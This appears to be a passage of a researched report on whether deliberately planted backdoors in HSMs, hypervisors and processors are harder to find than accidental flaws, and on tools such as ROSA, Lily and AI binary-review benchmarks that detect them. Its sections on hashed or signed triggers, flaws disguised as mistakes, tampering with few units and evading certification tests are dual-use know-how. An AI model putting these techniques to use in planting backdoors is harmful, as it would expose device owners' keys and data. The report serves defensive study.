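Jürg Spörndli, the engineer who examined the HC-500, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. By then the company had sold more than 1,700 machines. The NSA's fix stopped that attack but left the agency a harder one of its own. To customers, the exchange looked like a vendor responsibly patching an accidental flaw.

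Most employees did not know who owned the company, and some repaired weaknesses they took for mistakes. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, strengthened the Syrian voice encryptor, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and chosen to leave. From 1980 the mathematician Kjell-Ove Widman, who knew about the operation, replaced colleagues' secure ciphers with breakable ones and reassured suspicious customers.

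The planted flaws also helped countries that had not planted them. During the Falklands War of 1982, the Dutch navy shared its knowledge of Crypto AG's systems with Britain, according to Crypto Museum. GPDel found that, starting in 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service collected technical details of the weak devices so that it could break them too. For a model owner, even a flaw planted by a friendly government could therefore let a hostile government in.

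### Why exposure took until 2020

Swiss investigators correctly suspected the company more than forty years before the story became public. In 1977 a former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered it to weaken devices for export. GPDel reports that the federal office responsible for military communications examined a suspect machine from a neighbouring country and concluded in 1983 that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user documentation.

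The police investigated again after Iran arrested the company's salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months. Back in Switzerland, Bühler publicly accused the company of supplying rigged machines. The police questioned Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers, but only two of them could describe any alleged manipulation beyond hearsay. The final report, in May 1995, said that the police had failed to identify the company's true owners. The Swiss foreign intelligence service already knew who the owners were, but told the police it had no evidence that foreign services were behind the company.

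The Baltimore Sun reported the NSA's involvement with Crypto AG in December 1995, and the company's chief executive dismissed the allegations as "pure invention". German, Swiss and American journalists published proof in February 2020, based on leaked papers. According to the National Security Archive, the papers were a 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers.

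GPDel obtained the CIA history and the Swiss intelligence service's files. It had no doubt the history was genuine, though it found errors in the details about Switzerland. The evidence for foreign ownership and deliberately weak devices is therefore very strong. The percentages of traffic read are less certain, because they come from the intelligence services' accounts of their own success.

Crypto Museum says the CIA owned Omnisec, another Swiss maker of encryption equipment, as well as Crypto AG, and that Western intelligence services had some control over more than a dozen other firms. The claim about the other firms rests on unreleased documents, and Crypto Museum could not establish how much control the services had over at least one of them, Mils Electronic.

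### The Cavium allegation

The American chip designer Cavium, which Marvell bought in 2018, developed an HSM that cloud providers can install in their servers. Jacob Appelbaum, who had worked as a journalist on the Snowden documents, alleged in his doctoral thesis that the Snowden archive lists Cavium as a successful 'SIGINT "enabled" CPU vendor'. SIGINT is signals intelligence, or spying on communications. The allegation is in a footnote to the thesis, *Communication in a world of pervasive surveillance* (2022), which *Some new snippets from the Snowden documents* (2023) quotes.

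Appelbaum told Computer Weekly (*New revelations from the Snowden archive surface*) that "enabling" means deliberately adding vulnerabilities that the NSA can exploit, for example by sabotaging a random number generator. He said that developers and owners usually don't know about the sabotage, and he did not accuse Cavium of taking part. On this reading, an intruder could have altered a Cavium product, an employee could have cooperated with the NSA, or the company could have implemented a standard that the agency had weakened. The phrase also doesn't establish whether the flaw was in a chip or in software supplied with it.

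Nobody has published the document, so outsiders can't check its wording or learn which product it refers to. *Some new snippets from the Snowden documents* also points out several factual errors elsewhere in the thesis, such as confusing two families of NSA-approved ciphers. Those errors don't show that Appelbaum misread the entry on Cavium, but they are a reason to check his reading against the original. Schneier (2023), in *New Revelations from the Snowden Documents*, called the thesis's disclosures "nothing major".

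Marvell told Computer Weekly in 2023 that it does not implement backdoors for any government. It did not answer questions about whether the processors had changed since 2013, whether affected ones were still on sale, or whether it had investigated internally. In an undated letter to customers, Cavium co-founder Hussain wrote that neither Marvell nor Cavium had ever knowingly included or kept a vulnerability or backdoor in its products.

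Hussain acknowledges that some of Cavium's software libraries included Dual EC before 2014, as one of four random number generators that NIST recommended at the time. According to the letter, the algorithm was never in the chips themselves, and the equipment makers that bought them chose which algorithms to use. Cavium removed Dual EC from its libraries after the 2013 press reports and has not shipped it since. Hussain says the company's HSM, LiquidSecurity, never included Dual EC.

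Dual EC could explain the entry in the Snowden archive without any wrongdoing by Cavium, because the NSA might well have recorded a product as "enabled" if it offered a generator the agency could predict. But this is a guess about a document that Hussain does not claim to have seen. The word "knowingly" also does not exclude sabotage that Cavium never noticed, and a product without Dual EC could still have some other flaw. Appelbaum has called on Marvell to conduct a technical investigation and publish the results, which would be more useful than either side's assurances.

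### What it would mean for cloud HSMs

LiquidSecurity is a card that fits inside a server. Byrne explains in *Marvell Ups LiquidSecurity ECC Speed* that traditional HSMs were mostly standalone machines for banks and government agencies, while cloud providers wanted devices that many customers could share. Cavium's first card, introduced in 2015, combined its Octeon processor with its Nitrox III cryptographic accelerator and cost much less than established products. When Byrne wrote, cloud HSMs from all vendors made up 18% of a $700 million market, and Marvell expected their share to reach as much as half by 2027.

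The Snowden documents date from 2013 or earlier, so an entry in them can't refer to a finished LiquidSecurity card. The entry could still matter to the card's users if it described a flaw in a chip design that Cavium later reused, but nobody has shown that it did. Such a flaw in a shared HSM could expose the keys of many customers, including model owners who never chose the card and may not know who made it.

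### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The Chinese government has also raised the possibility of a planted flaw in an AI accelerator. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely.

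The regulator gave no technical evidence when it announced the summons, and both governments had commercial and political interests in the chip trade. The concern was mainly about locating chips or shutting them down remotely. A shutdown would interrupt confidential inference but would not by itself reveal weights or prompts.

### How much the silence proves

No confirmed case of a planted flaw in a commercial HSM, a hypervisor or a TEE is widely known. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such a flaw would be to come to light. Suppose a product has a probability p of containing a planted flaw, and that the flaw, if present, would have become public by now with probability d. If nothing has become public, the probability that the product contains a flaw is

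p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the prior probability p is 5%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and nine in ten planted flaws come to light, the absence of any report lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If only one in ten comes to light, the probability is still about 4.5%.

The history of Crypto AG suggests that d can stay low for a long time, partly because those who find a flaw may prefer to exploit it. When the Argentine navy found the weakness in its Crypto AG machines, it asked the company not to warn neighbouring countries because it wanted to use the weakness against them. Swiss intelligence kept its knowledge from the police for similar reasons.

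Much of the relevant evidence also remains secret. Computer Weekly quotes the journalist Ewen MacAskill's estimate that newspapers published only about 1% of the Snowden documents. Appelbaum says the archive describes another product, software with sabotaged key generation, but he does not name it. His thesis gives only a cryptographic hash, which would let him show later that the matching text existed in 2022. Readers cannot use the hash to check his claim until someone releases that text.

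Crypto AG's method would also probably work less well today. The company could supply secret ciphers to customers who had few experts of their own. Crypto Museum reports that by the late 1980s the NSA was finding it harder to design breakable ciphers that would survive academic scrutiny. Modern HSMs generally use published ciphers such as AES, so testers can compare their output with the correct answers. An attacker would therefore do better to weaken the key generation or the firmware around the cipher, as in the attacks on HSMs described earlier.

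## Are planted flaws harder to find than accidental ones, and why?

A planted flaw can do the same damage as an accidental one, but it can be harder to find because whoever plants it can choose where it goes, what activates it and which customers receive it. How much harder depends on the product, because some accidental flaws also show no outward sign and go undetected for years.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to restricted functions or information. In their model, every backdoor has four parts. An input source, such as a network connection, delivers data to a trigger, which is a check that only certain inputs pass. A payload then takes the system to the fourth part, a privileged state such as an administrator's session. For example, a login program might grant administrator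 rights to anyone who enters a password that matches a fixed string in its code.

This model fits an HSM that accepts a forged attestation when the request contains a secret value. It is a weaker fit for a key generator with only 40 secret bits, because that flaw has no trigger and weakens every key.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a planted flaw has a 128-bit trigger, like the one described earlier for subverted encryption. A tester who tries a billion random values a second for a year makes about 3.2 × 10^16 tries and has about a 10^−22 chance of finding the trigger.

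Most accidental flaws are easier to trigger than planted ones. Thomas and Francillon give the example of a login routine that copies a username and password into an 80-byte space without checking their length. Almost any input that is long enough will overwrite other memory. Even if only one input in a billion triggers a flaw, random testing at a thousand tries a second will find it in about 12 days on average.

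Modern fuzzers also do much better than random guessing. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that recent versions of AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, can split a comparison of several bytes into comparisons of single bytes. When the first byte is right, the program takes a new path, so the fuzzer keeps that input and starts on the next byte. A 128-bit value has 16 bytes with 256 possibilities each, so the fuzzer needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries. That figure counts only tries that change the right byte and nothing else, so a real search takes longer but is still feasible.

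An attacker can block this method by storing only a cryptographic hash of the trigger. The program then hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash. After about 256 tries, the fuzzer will find an input whose hash starts with the right byte. But any change to that input produces a completely different hash, so the partial match doesn't help the fuzzer match the second byte. A signature check is stronger still, because even an analyst who finds it cannot activate the flaw. The program contains the attacker's public key and accepts only messages signed with the matching private key.

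In most programs, someone reading the code might wonder why a login routine contains an extra hash or signature check. HSM firmware and attestation code contain many such checks, so one more would attract less attention.

The fuzzer must also track which path the program takes. If testers have the source code, AFL++ can add instructions that record the path. If they have only the compiled program, AFL++ can run it in an emulator, which is slower. The buyer of a sealed HSM often has neither, and can only send requests and examine the replies. To find even an unhashed trigger, the buyer must then guess all 128 bits at once.

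Thomas and Francillon report that documented backdoors generally have simple triggers, such as fixed usernames and passwords. But simple triggers are the easiest to find, so attackers may use hashed ones more often than the known cases suggest.

### Flaws that do not crash

A fuzzer can trigger a backdoor without detecting it because, as Kokkonis and colleagues point out, a well-written backdoor doesn't cause the crashes that fuzzers usually look for.

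Many accidental flaws don't cause a crash either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw called Fabricked, which lets a malicious hypervisor stop an AMD processor from setting up SEV-SNP's table of page ownership. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The processor still reports that SEV-SNP started successfully, so a test that checked only for error messages would have missed the flaw.

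Crash detection is better at finding memory errors than logic errors, whether or not someone planted them. Developers make both kinds of mistake, but an attacker can choose to plant a logic error.

It is unclear how much this choice helps the attacker over a product's lifetime. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured the time between the introduction and repair of flaws in open-source projects. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the researchers found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw, although memory errors should have had shorter lives if crashes made them much easier to find. In Chromium, errors in managing memory and other resources lasted 770 days on average, and flaws in security measures such as authentication and cryptography lasted 736. The arrival of modern fuzzers did not significantly shorten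 the lives of memory errors, but the researchers called for more work on this question.

### Flaws written to look like mistakes

Thomas and Francillon classify suspicious constructs by whether the code itself provides the path from the trigger to the payload. If it does, as with a hidden password, they call the construct an intentional backdoor, because someone must have written that path on purpose. If the path exists only because a bug lets an attacker hijack the program, it could be a mistake. They call it a deniable backdoor if non-technical evidence suggests intent and an accidental vulnerability otherwise, so an analyst who has only the code can't tell the two apart.

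A project's history can supply some of the missing evidence. The repository may show who added the flaw and when, and comparing releases may show whether the vendor had a legitimate reason for the change. Code that only raises a user's privileges and never runs in normal operation is also suspicious. Thomas and Francillon acknowledge that these methods rely on human judgement and do not prove intent.

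One study examined eleven real backdoors, several of them in routers, and concluded that none was deniable. One D-Link router skipped the login for any browser that identified itself with a string containing "joel backdoor" spelled backwards. But the sample can't show how often attackers disguise flaws as mistakes, because anyone who found a well-disguised flaw would probably have recorded it as an accident.

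Thomas and Francillon describe a deniable backdoor that Andriesse and Bos built to show that the method works. The pair modified nginx, a popular web server, so that it used two variables before setting them, a common programming error. A specially malformed web request exploited the error and ran code hidden inside the program's ordinary machine instructions.

Disguising a planted flaw as an accidental one helps the attacker mainly after someone finds it. A planted memory error may be easier to find than a hidden password, because a fuzzer can use it to crash the program. But if the finder takes it for a mistake, the vendor will release a patch without looking for an intruder or other planted flaws.

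### Altering only a few units

An accidental design flaw is in every unit, so a researcher who buys one unit can find it for all customers. Someone who tampers with hardware in transit can alter a few machines and leave the rest untouched.

Suppose an attacker has altered K of a data centre's N servers, and staff inspect n servers at random. The chance that they pick at least one altered server is approximately

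1 − (1 − n/N)^K

If the attacker has altered 5 of 10,000 servers, inspecting 100 at random gives about a 5% chance of including at least one altered server. Staff would need to inspect about 4,500 to have a 95% chance.

| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Chance that 100 inspections include one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 5% | 4,500 |
| 50 | 40% | 580 |
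| 500 | 99% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

These figures assume that staff always recognise an altered server when they inspect it. If they recognise it only half the time, 4,500 inspections give a 72% chance of finding at least one of the five, and inspecting all 10,000 gives 97%.

Altering so few servers limits how much user data the attacker can collect. If the service spreads requests evenly, five servers out of 10,000 handle 0.05% of prompts. The limit matters much less for stealing the weights, because a single server that loads the whole model holds a complete copy.

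Software usually reaches all customers in the same form, as the altered versions of Juniper's ScreenOS and SolarWinds' Orion did. An attacker who controlled a vendor's signing process could send a special version to one customer, but customers could detect this by comparing hashes of their copies, which they can't do with circuit boards.

### Tests the attacker can read in advance

Buyers of HSMs often rely on certification, and its rules are public. FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic devices and software, has requirements in eleven areas, including access control, key handling and erasure, physical security, self-tests, and the vendor's development and delivery procedures. Accredited laboratories review the vendor's documents and test the product. They also run each approved algorithm on known inputs and check the outputs. Related rules cover the source of randomness.

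Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor describes the product's security functions and the threats they should resist, and a laboratory evaluates these claims to a chosen depth. From the fourth of seven assurance levels up, evaluators can see the source code, although they may check only a sample of it. At that level they also try to break into the product, and they examine how the vendor delivers it and protects the sites where it is developed.

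Both schemes can catch many mistakes, but neither requires a laboratory to show that the product contains no hidden functions. A device that misbehaves only after a rare trigger will give correct outputs for the known test inputs. Statistical tests of a randomness source examine its raw noise, but a device with a planted flaw could generate keys without using that noise.

An attacker can run the same tests privately and revise the flaw until they no longer detect it. Juniper's intruder did something similar by changing the expected result of a self-test. Honest developers also run tests and fix what they find, so accidental flaws in finished products have passed the vendor's tests too, though by chance rather than by design.

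Certification also depends on assumptions about where the buyer will use the device. In 2025 the HSM maker Entrust had to fix several flaws in its nShield appliances. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, someone with physical access could get past the tamper label, open the chassis without leaving evidence, and gain debugging access. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59694* (2025) describes how an attacker could permanently modify firmware on the board that manages the chassis. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59696 Detail*, an attacker could also use that board to change or erase the record of tampering.

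Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) responds that an attack would take time and hands-on access, that no customer has reported one, and that new units have the fix. Entrust also says that Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 call for physically secure sites. But someone who handled an unpatched unit on its way to such a site could have used these accidental flaws to plant a deliberate one without leaving visible traces.

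### How long accidental flaws last

If planting a flaw made it much harder to find, known planted flaws should have lasted longer than accidental ones. The best figures for accidental flaws come from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who studied 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and estimated the time from the code change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. They checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. Their estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years, but averages over large groups are much more reliable.

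| Project | Use | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QEMU | Emulates hardware for virtual machines | 4.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Linux kernel | Core of the operating system; includes the KVM hypervisor | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | Cryptographic library | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities studied | | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that last longer than t days is

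e^(−t/1501)

By this formula, about 45% of accidental flaws last longer than the 40 months that Juniper's swapped constant went unnoticed. About 84% outlast the nine months of the SolarWinds backdoor, and 98% outlast the five weeks of the one in XZ Utils. An exponential distribution also means that flaws don't become easier to find as they age. Developers fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, whatever their age.

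Two other sources show that accidental flaws can last for years. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, though GitHub says its method probably overstates the time. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds, most of which are not listed in the catalogue of vulnerabilities. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years.

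Some accidental flaws in Qu's data also appeared only in rare circumstances. One bug lasted 19 years because it appeared only after a particular test had run repeatedly for about 20 minutes on a machine that was short of memory. Race conditions, errors that depend on the exact timing of events, lasted 5.1 years on average.

All these averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. Qu notes that a bug introduced in 2022 can't yet have a ten-year lifetime, so recent bugs may look shorter-lived than they are. Undiscovered cases also bias the record of planted flaws, perhaps more strongly. Crypto AG's customers used weakened machines for decades, and researchers may have recorded some deniable backdoors as accidents. The comparison is also uneven because Alexopoulos and colleagues counted from the code change to the repair, while the figures for planted flaws run from release to discovery.

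Attackers can also shorten a planted flaw's life by using it, as when the break-in at FireEye exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. An attacker who used a flaw rarely might keep it much longer. So the published cases don't show that planted flaws last longer than accidental ones, but there are too few cases to rule it out.

### Fourteen flaws in one HSM

Figures from open-source projects may not apply to HSMs, because fewer people look for flaws in them. According to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, security teams seldom evaluate HSMs because the devices are expensive and are kept in secure locations. Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, examined one model from a major vendor and presented the results in 2019. *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (Schneier, 2019) quotes the researchers as saying that the vendor's products are usually found in major banks and large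 cloud providers.

The HSM was a card inside an ordinary server, and Ledger assumed an attacker who had taken over that server but had no login for the HSM. Customers could install their own modules on the HSM, and the researchers used this feature to look inside it. The main program ran with full privileges on a Linux kernel from 2009. The researchers found a few flaws by studying the firmware by hand, but an attacker would have needed to log in to use any of them.

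They then wrote a simple fuzzer for the functions that needed no login. It took example requests from the vendor's documentation and randomly changed some of their bytes on the way to the HSM. The fuzzer found about 14 flaws, all memory errors.

One of these flaws let an attacker run code on the HSM without logging in. Ledger's researchers used it to extract every secret key, alter the random number generator so that future keys were predictable, and install an implant that survived a full firmware update. An attacker who planted a flaw would want much the same results, but the researchers achieved them without any tampering at the vendor.

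They also found a way to bypass the firmware signature check, which an attacker could use to install a malicious update. They found this logic error by reverse engineering, not with the fuzzer. The vendor has since fixed the flaws.

Ledger's results suggest that accidental memory errors can survive in an HSM because few people look for them, and that simple tools may find many of them once someone looks. A competent attacker would be more likely to plant a logic error like the one in the signature check. Specialists had to find that error manually, after they had already got inside the device.

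### A signature flaw in AMD's processors

An accidental logic error in AMD's processors lasted much longer than Juniper's swapped constant. It affected the check on microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how a processor executes programs. AMD can update microcode after a processor has been sold, and the processor is supposed to accept only updates that AMD has signed. The Google researchers who found the flaw named it EntrySign, and *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their published explanation.

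To check an update, the processor reduces both AMD's public key and the update's contents to short fingerprints. It should have used a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. AMD instead used CMAC, which is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Apart from an extra step for the last block, CMAC processes a message block by block using

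cᵢ = E(K, cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a block of the message, cᵢ is the running result, E is the cipher AES, K is the key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Someone who knows K can calculate every cᵢ, so they can change the message and then choose one block that returns the running result to its original value. The final fingerprint then stays the same.

All processors that accept the same updates need the same key K, so extracting it from one chip exposes the others. The researchers found that the key from a first-generation Zen processor was an example key printed in a NIST publication. AMD had reused it until at least the fourth generation. With this key, they could forge public keys that had the same fingerprint as AMD's and create malicious updates that shared a signature with a genuine one.

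To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator access to the host, outside any virtual machine, which a malicious hypervisor would have. AMD rates the flaw as high severity and says it could let an attacker defeat SEV-SNP's protection of a virtual machine. Solar Designer reports that in Google's demonstration, the processor's random-number instruction always returned 4. The researchers also made the instruction mark its result as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. A real attacker could leave out that safeguard and make the keys generated inside a TEE predictable.

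Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. AMD had sold Zen processors since 2017, so the flaw had been in its products for about seven years. In April 2025 AMD added the fifth Zen generation to its list of affected products. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) says that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Customers can check for the fix in an SEV-SNP attestation report. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

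In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, Solar Designer thinks AMD's engineers probably misunderstood CMAC when they used an example key in a processor's security check, though the choice could look like sabotage. They may have expected CMAC to behave like HMAC, a related method that remains as strong as its underlying hash function even when everyone knows the key. Google's researchers had the key before they recognised it as an example, so a different fixed key would not have stopped them.

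A spy agency would also have had reason to avoid a published key, because it gave rival states the same access. No public evidence suggests that anyone planted the flaw, but a planted version could have used exactly the same design, and examining the processor alone would not have shown whether the flaw was deliberate.

Like EntrySign, StackWarp is an accidental flaw that has defeated SEV-SNP. The German research centre CISPA says it allows a complete takeover of a protected virtual machine. It affects all five Zen generations when hyperthreading, which lets two tasks share a processor core, is on.

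### HSMs and hypervisors compared

An attacker's advantages depend largely on who can inspect the product. Researchers can download an open-source hypervisor and study it for years, but few can do the same with an HSM or a cloud provider's private hypervisor.

| What an attacker can do | In an HSM | In a hypervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a rare trigger | Strong advantage, because most buyers can test only from outside | Small advantage in open code if the trigger is a fixed value; large if the code checks a hash or signature |
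| Avoid crashes | Strong advantage if nobody reads the firmware | Some advantage, but reviewers of open code may spot the error |
| Imitate a mistake | Strong advantage, because outsiders can't see the firmware's history | Weaker in open projects, where the history shows who made each change |
| Alter only a few units | Strong advantage for an attacker who intercepts deliveries | Weak if customers can compare their copies |
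| Prepare for known tests | Strong advantage where buyers rely on certification | Weaker where independent researchers keep trying new methods |

All five advantages are substantial for HSMs, although the fourth matters less to a model owner who has only a few devices and can examine them all. So a planted flaw in an HSM is probably harder to find than a typical accidental one. Ledger's fuzzer would probably have missed a flaw that checked for a hashed trigger and caused no crash. The researchers might also have missed it when they read the firmware, because they were looking for exploitable mistakes.

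For open-source hypervisors, the difference is probably smaller. An attacker can still hide a hashed trigger or imitate a mistake, but anyone can read the code and see who changed it. Reviewing the source helps only if the finished program matches it, which was not the case at SolarWinds. Moriconi, Neergaard and colleagues showed in *Reflections on trusting Docker* (2023) that malware in an automated build system can reinsert itself when developers update that system.

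A private hypervisor such as AWS's is closer to an HSM. Customers have no copy to test or compare, so the provider could run an altered version on a few hosts without customers noticing. Customers depend on the provider and its chosen auditors to find both planted and accidental flaws.

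## Which methods find planted flaws in code and firmware?

Planted flaws often cause no crash, so Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA, a tool that gives the fuzzer AFL++ a different test oracle (the rule for deciding whether something has gone wrong). ROSA looks for inputs that make a program behave differently from how it behaves on similar inputs.

### ROSA: comparing similar inputs

The ROSA paper uses the example of sudo, a standard Unix program that runs a command with another user's rights if the user enters the right password. The planted backdoor is a second password, "let_me_in", that always works. Wrong passwords should all produce an error message, so a wrong password that runs the command is suspicious. ROSA detects the difference through sudo's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program and so on.

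ROSA doesn't know in advance which inputs ought to behave alike, so it groups them by the path they take through the code:

1. AFL++ feeds the program varied inputs for about a minute. ROSA records each input's path and the types of system call it causes, and keeps an example of each distinct path.
2. AFL++ then fuzzes the program for much longer, eight hours in the published tests. For each new input, ROSA finds the stored example with the most similar path.
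3. ROSA compares the types of system call that the two inputs caused. If they differ at all, it reports the new input.
4. An analyst runs both inputs again, looks at the calls that differ, and decides whether the new input gained access it shouldn't have.

ROSA measures how similar two paths are by counting the jumps between blocks of code that only one of them takes. Suppose a new input takes jumps 1, 2, 3 and 4, while stored example A takes jumps 1 and 3 and example B takes only jump 2. The new input differs from A by two jumps and from B by three, so ROSA compares it with A. If the new input reads a file and A doesn't, ROSA reports the new input.

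If the first step is too short, ROSA misses some kinds of legitimate input and later reports them as suspicious. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor during this step, and ROSA will store the result as normal. That happened in about 6% of runs, but it never prevented ROSA from finding the backdoor.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA, a backdoor-detection tool, on 17 programs with backdoors. Seven of the backdoors were real, taken from router firmware and the attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. ROSA found all 17, taking 1.5 hours on average, and left an analyst about seven inputs per program to check, at roughly two minutes per input. An earlier tool, Stringer, searches compiled programs for text that might be a secret trigger. It was nearly 2,000 times faster but found only 4 of the 17 and gave the analyst an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

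Single runs were less reliable than the total suggests, and 24 of the 180 failed. ROSA never found the backdoor in a Belkin router with standard starting inputs, but it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs once the researchers chose inputs aimed at the code that reads web addresses. ROSA's comparison caught the backdoor in every run where AFL++ triggered it, so the only failed runs were those where AFL++ never triggered it. Repeating the search therefore helps. ROSA missed the ProFTPD backdoor in 4 of 10 runs, and at that rate three independent runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time.

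Repeated testing does not help find a backdoor if its trigger is a message signed with the attacker's private key. The researchers left the XZ Utils backdoor out of their tests because it had such a trigger.

### Lily: comparing a new version with the old

ROSA suits occasional audits of finished programs. Kokkonis and colleagues designed a second tool, Lily (2026), for developers who want to check every commit, which requires results within minutes and very few false alarms.

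Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and reports an input only if it meets two conditions. First, the input must cause a combination of system-call types in the new version that none of the project's stored test inputs causes, which excludes new features that ordinary inputs already use. Second, the input must not cause that combination in the old version, which excludes odd behaviour that was already there. On safe commits, Lily raised false alarms in 14% of runs with only the first condition, 10% with only the second, and 0.2% with both.

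Lily also points to the responsible lines of code. The altered release of vsFTPd differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these down to seven, which together gave a remote attacker a command prompt. For all 13 programs tested, the average report had at most 12 lines, even where two releases differed by about two million lines.

The researchers ran Lily 20 times on each of 432 safe commits, 50 safe releases, 13 commits with a backdoor and 50 releases with a backdoor.

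| Setting | Backdoored commits detected | Backdoored releases detected | False alarms on safe commits | False alarms on safe releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal mode | 90% | 83% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Normal mode, after an attacker corrupts the stored test inputs | 54% | 46% | – | – |
| Hardened mode (detection measured with corrupted inputs) | 90% | 84% | 2.5% | 18% |

For every 1,000 safe commits, a project would get about two false alarms, each with a short report. Most maintainers could accept that. The release figures depend heavily on a few programs. Two updates to one sound library caused 40 of the 43 false alarms, and three programs whose older versions had immature fuzzing set-ups accounted for most of the missed backdoors.

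Kokkonis and colleagues also considered five ways to evade Lily. Spreading a backdoor over several commits, as the PHP attackers did, made no difference. Hiding it in code that the fuzzer seldom reaches is a more serious problem, because fuzzing covered an average of only about 32% of the code in a sample of 337 changes. The table shows what happened when an attacker corrupted the stored inputs that define normal behaviour. The hardened mode discards suspect inputs and fully restores detection, but it raises many more false alarms, so the researchers suggest using it on a random sample of changes.

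Lily detects only flaws that someone adds after a project starts using it. The researchers recommend auditing the existing code with ROSA first.

### Products that make few system calls

ROSA and Lily are based on the assumption that a backdoor needs system calls to do anything useful. This assumption is reasonable for a web server but often wrong for the components that confidential inference relies on. A hypervisor divides up memory by writing directly to tables that the processor reads. A planted flaw could give one virtual machine access to another's memory by changing one entry in such a table, without making a system call. HSM firmware that runs without a conventional operating system makes no system calls either.

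These tools are better suited to some products, such as the HSM that Ledger examined, which ran its main program on Linux, and the hardware emulator QEMU, which is an ordinary program that makes system calls. But both tools record only the types of call, not their contents. An HSM that accepts a forged attestation document sends back a key instead of an error message, but it may use the same type of call for both, so the tools could miss the difference. ROSA also works only on Linux programs for x86 processors, and the tester needs a copy of the program, which the buyer of a sealed HSM usually doesn't have.

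Someone could adapt the idea by recording other effects, such as changes to memory tables or which keys the firmware uses. ROSA's comparison would then flag a request that followed almost the same path as a harmless one but gave access to another customer's memory. Neither paper tests this adaptation.

Even an adapted version would probably miss a weakened key generator, because no request would stand out from the others. Lily wouldn't detect the switch from a sound generator to a weak one either, because its baseline would come from the version that already contains the weak one. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to trace where the random bits come from and ask how the designers chose each constant.

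### AI review of compiled programs

An expert can look for planted flaws by reading compiled code, but the work is slow. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do part of this work. The researchers added backdoors to four open-source network programs, including a web server and a remote-login server, then compiled the programs and removed the names of functions and variables. They gave the agents the compiled programs and free analysis tools such as Ghidra, which translates machine instructions into rough C code. In most tasks, the agents had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. The backdoors were fairly simple, and the researchers thought a skilled human could find them relatively easily.

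In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, 49%. Models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28% of the time. If one of 1,000 firmware images had a planted flaw, a reviewer with those error rates would raise about 280 false alarms and have about an even chance of finding the flaw.

Error rates vary widely between models. On the benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49% and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting scored 46% and raised none. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, far too few to show that a model meets the 0.001% false-alarm rate that Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need.

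One failure shows why disguised flaws are hard for these models to find. The researchers added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, to make it run any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but concluded that this was probably the program's normal script feature without checking where the command came from.

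*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) reports results for newer models on a different test, SRE-Bench. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, so that no model could have seen the source code in training. They combined these with 44 protections against analysis to produce 262 compiled programs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 61.4% and fully solved 31.5% of the programs. Zhang concludes that the ability to find flaws in source code does not yet carry over to compiled code.

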